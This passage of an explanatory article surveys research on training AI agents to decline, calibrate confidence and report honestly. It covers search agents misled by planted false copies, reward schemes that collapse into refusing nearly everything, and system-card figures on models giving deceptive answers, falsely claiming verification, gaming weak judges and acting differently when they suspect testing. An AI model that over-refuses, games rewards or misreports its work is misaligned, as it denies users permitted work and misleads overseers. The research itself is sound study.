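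Even the remaining refusals depended little on the evidence. When the researchers deleted the evidence, every model they tested declined only 5 to 10 percentage points more often than when they left it in.

They also added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to the collection the agents searched, without removing the true source. This overturned 58% to 73% of the previously correct answers. The copies worked mainly by filling the top search results, so the agent stopped before it reached the original source. When the agent found that source, eight copies misled it no more often than one. Like near-copies of a single test, the extra pages made the answer look better supported without adding evidence.

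Yang and colleagues trained their agent on altered versions of the collection for which they knew the right response. The correct answer stayed the same when they duplicated the true source or added copies of a claim, and it changed when they rewrote the source. When they deleted the source, the agent was supposed to decline. They first used supervised training to teach the agent to search past the copies. They then used reinforcement learning, which penalized wrong answers and gave a bonus for finding the original source even if the final answer was wrong.

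When eight false copies were present, the trained agent switched to the false claim on 29% to 31% of the questions it had otherwise answered correctly. It found the original source nearly four times as often as before, but only 26% to 27% of the time. Unlike Yin's model, it learned to look for more evidence as well as to decline, probably because the training showed it how to search further and rewarded it for finding the source.

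### How training can end in constant refusal

A model can avoid every penalty by refusing every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, show how easily training can produce such a model. Their search agents earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for declining. Some began reinforcement learning directly, while others first learned from 5,000 examples of successful searches:

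| Start of training | Reward for declining | Questions declined | Correct, of all questions | Correct, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| No examples | 0.05 | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| No examples | 0.20 | 92.1% | 0% | 0% |
| With examples | 0 | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| With examples | 0.20 | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
| With examples | 0.80 | 44.1% | 42.6% | 74.7% |

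When declining gets a reward of 0.05, answering has the higher expected reward if the chance of being right is above 5%. The same model could learn to answer about half the questions correctly, so refusing 99.9% of them was a very poor policy. But answering requires a search with several steps, and an untrained agent often gets one of them wrong, while refusing is easy and always gets the small reward. An agent that settles on refusing early in training gets no more practice at answering.

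Zhang and colleagues avoid this by setting a different reward for declining each question. They estimate p, the chance that a version of the model trained without refusals answers the question correctly, and set the reward for declining at 1 − p^0.2. That reward is 0.13 for a question the model gets right half the time and 0.45 for one it gets right 5% of the time. Answering has the higher expected reward if p is above about 25%. The system also lowers the reward when the model declines more often than expected.

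Among agents that started with examples, the method raised the share of their answers that were correct from 55.9% to 66.2%. The share of all questions answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. The method needs training questions with known answers to estimate p.

Che and colleagues found that a model can also stop answering questions it already answers well. Suppose L is 4.5, so that answering pays only above 82%. Half the questions are easy, and the model gets 90% of them right. The other half are hard, and it gets 20% right. The expected rewards for answering are

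easy: 0.9 × 5.5 − 4.5 = 0.45

hard: 0.2 × 5.5 − 4.5 = −3.4

The best policy is to answer only the easy questions. But the model uses many of the same parameters to decide whether to answer each question, so training it to answer fewer hard questions can also make it answer fewer easy ones. Since answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question on average, training pushes the model towards refusal overall.

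The rewards from easy questions ought to counter this push. So should the KL penalty, a standard part of such training that discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour. If a is the probability of answering a question and v is the log-odds of a, each training step changes v in proportion to

a(1 − a) × [expected reward for answering − β(v − v₀)]

Here v₀ is the original value of v, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The factor in front is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The reward and the KL penalty therefore both have less and less effect as the model approaches constant refusal. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.5 towards 0, so a developer who watches only that number will see steady improvement.

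The researchers tested this on trivia questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. On 500 held-out easier questions, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer these questions, it still got 94% to 97% right. In a comparison run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000.

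A single run with a larger, 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, stayed near zero for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered. Che and colleagues chose the questions so that answering all of them would lose points, and each model made its choice with its first word. They did not test refusals in free text. Training with milder penalties or easier questions may avoid the problem.

A widely used training algorithm, GRPO, can make matters worse by cancelling the chosen penalty. It samples several responses to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight responses decline and earn 0, while the other six are wrong and earn −L. The average is −0.75L and the standard deviation is 0.43L, so each refusal gets a score of

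0.75L / 0.43L ≈ 1.7

This is the same for every L. With L set to 0.1, an agent should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 9%. But Yang and colleagues found that an agent trained this way declined 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. They solved the problem by leaving out the division. Che and colleagues show that the division can also make a model answer when it should decline. Once answers become rare, the division moves the effective threshold to 50%, whatever the penalty, so a model that should answer only above 82% learns to answer at 60%.

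### Training confidence and declining later

Che and colleagues suggest removing the option to decline from training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports its confidence c. Its reward is

α × y + 1 − (y − c)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which rewards honest confidence. A separate rule withholds any answer with confidence below the threshold, but only once the model is in use.

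The weight α has to be large enough to make the model try. Suppose it has a 30% chance of solving a problem and reports 0.3. Without the first term, its expected reward is 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79, but it can earn 1 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0. With α = 2, an honest attempt earns 1.39 on average and a deliberate failure still earns 1. Che and colleagues show that α must be above 1 for better answers always to earn more reward. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out the conditions for a much wider range of rewards and find that models learn to game poorly designed ones on some questions in practical datasets.

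When Che and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, the share of questions with confidence above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They read the confidence from the model's internal state with a simple statistical tool. The confidence written in a model's report, which is what a user sees, may be less reliable.

Another option is to train a separate add-on that scores the original model's answers and withholds the doubtful ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with reinforcement learning that penalizes mistakes, using Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning brought no consistent improvement, though each run used only 504 questions. Using the add-on's scores instead of the original model's own confidence raised the share of trivia questions answered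 from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

On a second set of questions, the add-on still scored lower than it would have by refusing every question. A confidence threshold that works on one code base might likewise fail on another, where the agent makes different mistakes and the tests have different gaps.

### What developers do in training

Developers have used some of these ideas in their products. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, with a reward for admitting it. In some coding tasks, the model had no access to the network or the hardware it needed. In other tasks, its tools returned errors, or the user asked about an image that was not there. OpenAI compared the result with its earlier model o3:

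| Evaluation | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses in coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses when browsing tools fail | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions declined (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

A response counts as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The first three evaluations closely resemble the training tasks. AbstentionBench, which other researchers designed, covers more kinds of unanswerable question. The improvement there was much smaller, which suggests that the training generalized only partly. The two models also differ in other ways, so the training on impossible tasks may not explain all of the improvement.

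Admitting failure too readily would also be a problem, but the four figures would not reveal it because they count only cases where something is missing or wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) adds a check for excessive caution by sampling ordinary conversations and including unnecessary requests for confirmation among the deceptive behaviours it tracks.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in training a model to report honestly on its own answers. After answering, the model is prompted to write a "confession" that lists what the answer was supposed to do, states whether it did so, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A second model grades the confession for honesty alone. The grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps what it gained by cheating.

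In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a trained version of GPT-5 Thinking broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure is a share of all cases, including those with no violation. If the model had broken instructions in half of the cases, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations. OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that the model could fool. As the model learned to exploit the judge, its answers got worse but its confessions became more accurate.

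When the model failed to confess, usually either it had not realized its mistake or the instructions were ambiguous. Underdetermined verification often involves the same kind of unnoticed mistake. A confession could reveal that an agent never ran its tests, but an agent that ran them without thinking to test a $50 order would have nothing to confess. The judge has a similar difficulty. It can check an admission against the record, but a report that all is well may be as hard to check as the program itself. The list of uncertainties seems more promising, because an agent could use it to name inputs it had not tested even if it believed the program was right.

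OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation that measures how often models make misleading statements at the end of coding tasks, including false reports of verification. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to say so. OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to provoke such behaviour and left out its standard instructions against it, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

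OpenAI also had both models finish 54,218 tasks taken from its employees' coding sessions, with simulated tools. An automatic monitor flagged minor problems, a category that includes overstated confidence and premature claims of success, in 13.6% of Astra's runs and 19.5% of Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected it was being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and a model may report more carefully when it suspects this. According to the card, the improvement came from changes throughout training, from choosing data to grading answers, so it isn't clear which of them made Astra's reports more honest.

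Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. This differs from overlooking a weak test, since the model knows the claim is false.

### How close this comes to an agent's own tests

None of these experiments trained a model to judge whether its own passing tests could have failed. Yin used causal claims, Liang and colleagues used questions with missing premises, and the studies of collapse used factual questions. OpenAI's coding evaluations measure whether the agent reports its actions truthfully. An agent that ran the three shipping tests and reported that all three passed would do well in such an evaluation, even if it believed the tests settled the question.

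A developer could apply the threshold reward to coding tasks by rewarding each claim of success that turns out to be right. A mediocre agent would learn something about its tests from this, because its claims after passing weak suites would often be wrong. A better agent would learn less, because its code is usually correct even when the tests are weak. In the Bayes example, the agent with the easier task has a 0.95 probability of being correct after passing the weak suite. This is well above the 0.75 threshold, so claiming success after a pass is always the better choice, and the agent has no reason to tell a weak suite from a strong one.

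Teaching that distinction would require a reward that depends on the tests as well as the program. A developer could adapt EchoSpec's method of changing the evidence while keeping the question the same. The agent would get the same correct shipping function twice, once with a test suite that includes a $50 order and once with a suite that doesn't. Reporting "verified" would earn a reward only in the first case. In the second, the agent would earn it by naming the missing test or, better still, by writing and running it. The developer could use mutants that the agent never sees to check which suites are adequate. The training would also need plenty of adequate suites, because an agent that saw only weak ones could earn the full reward by calling everything unverified.
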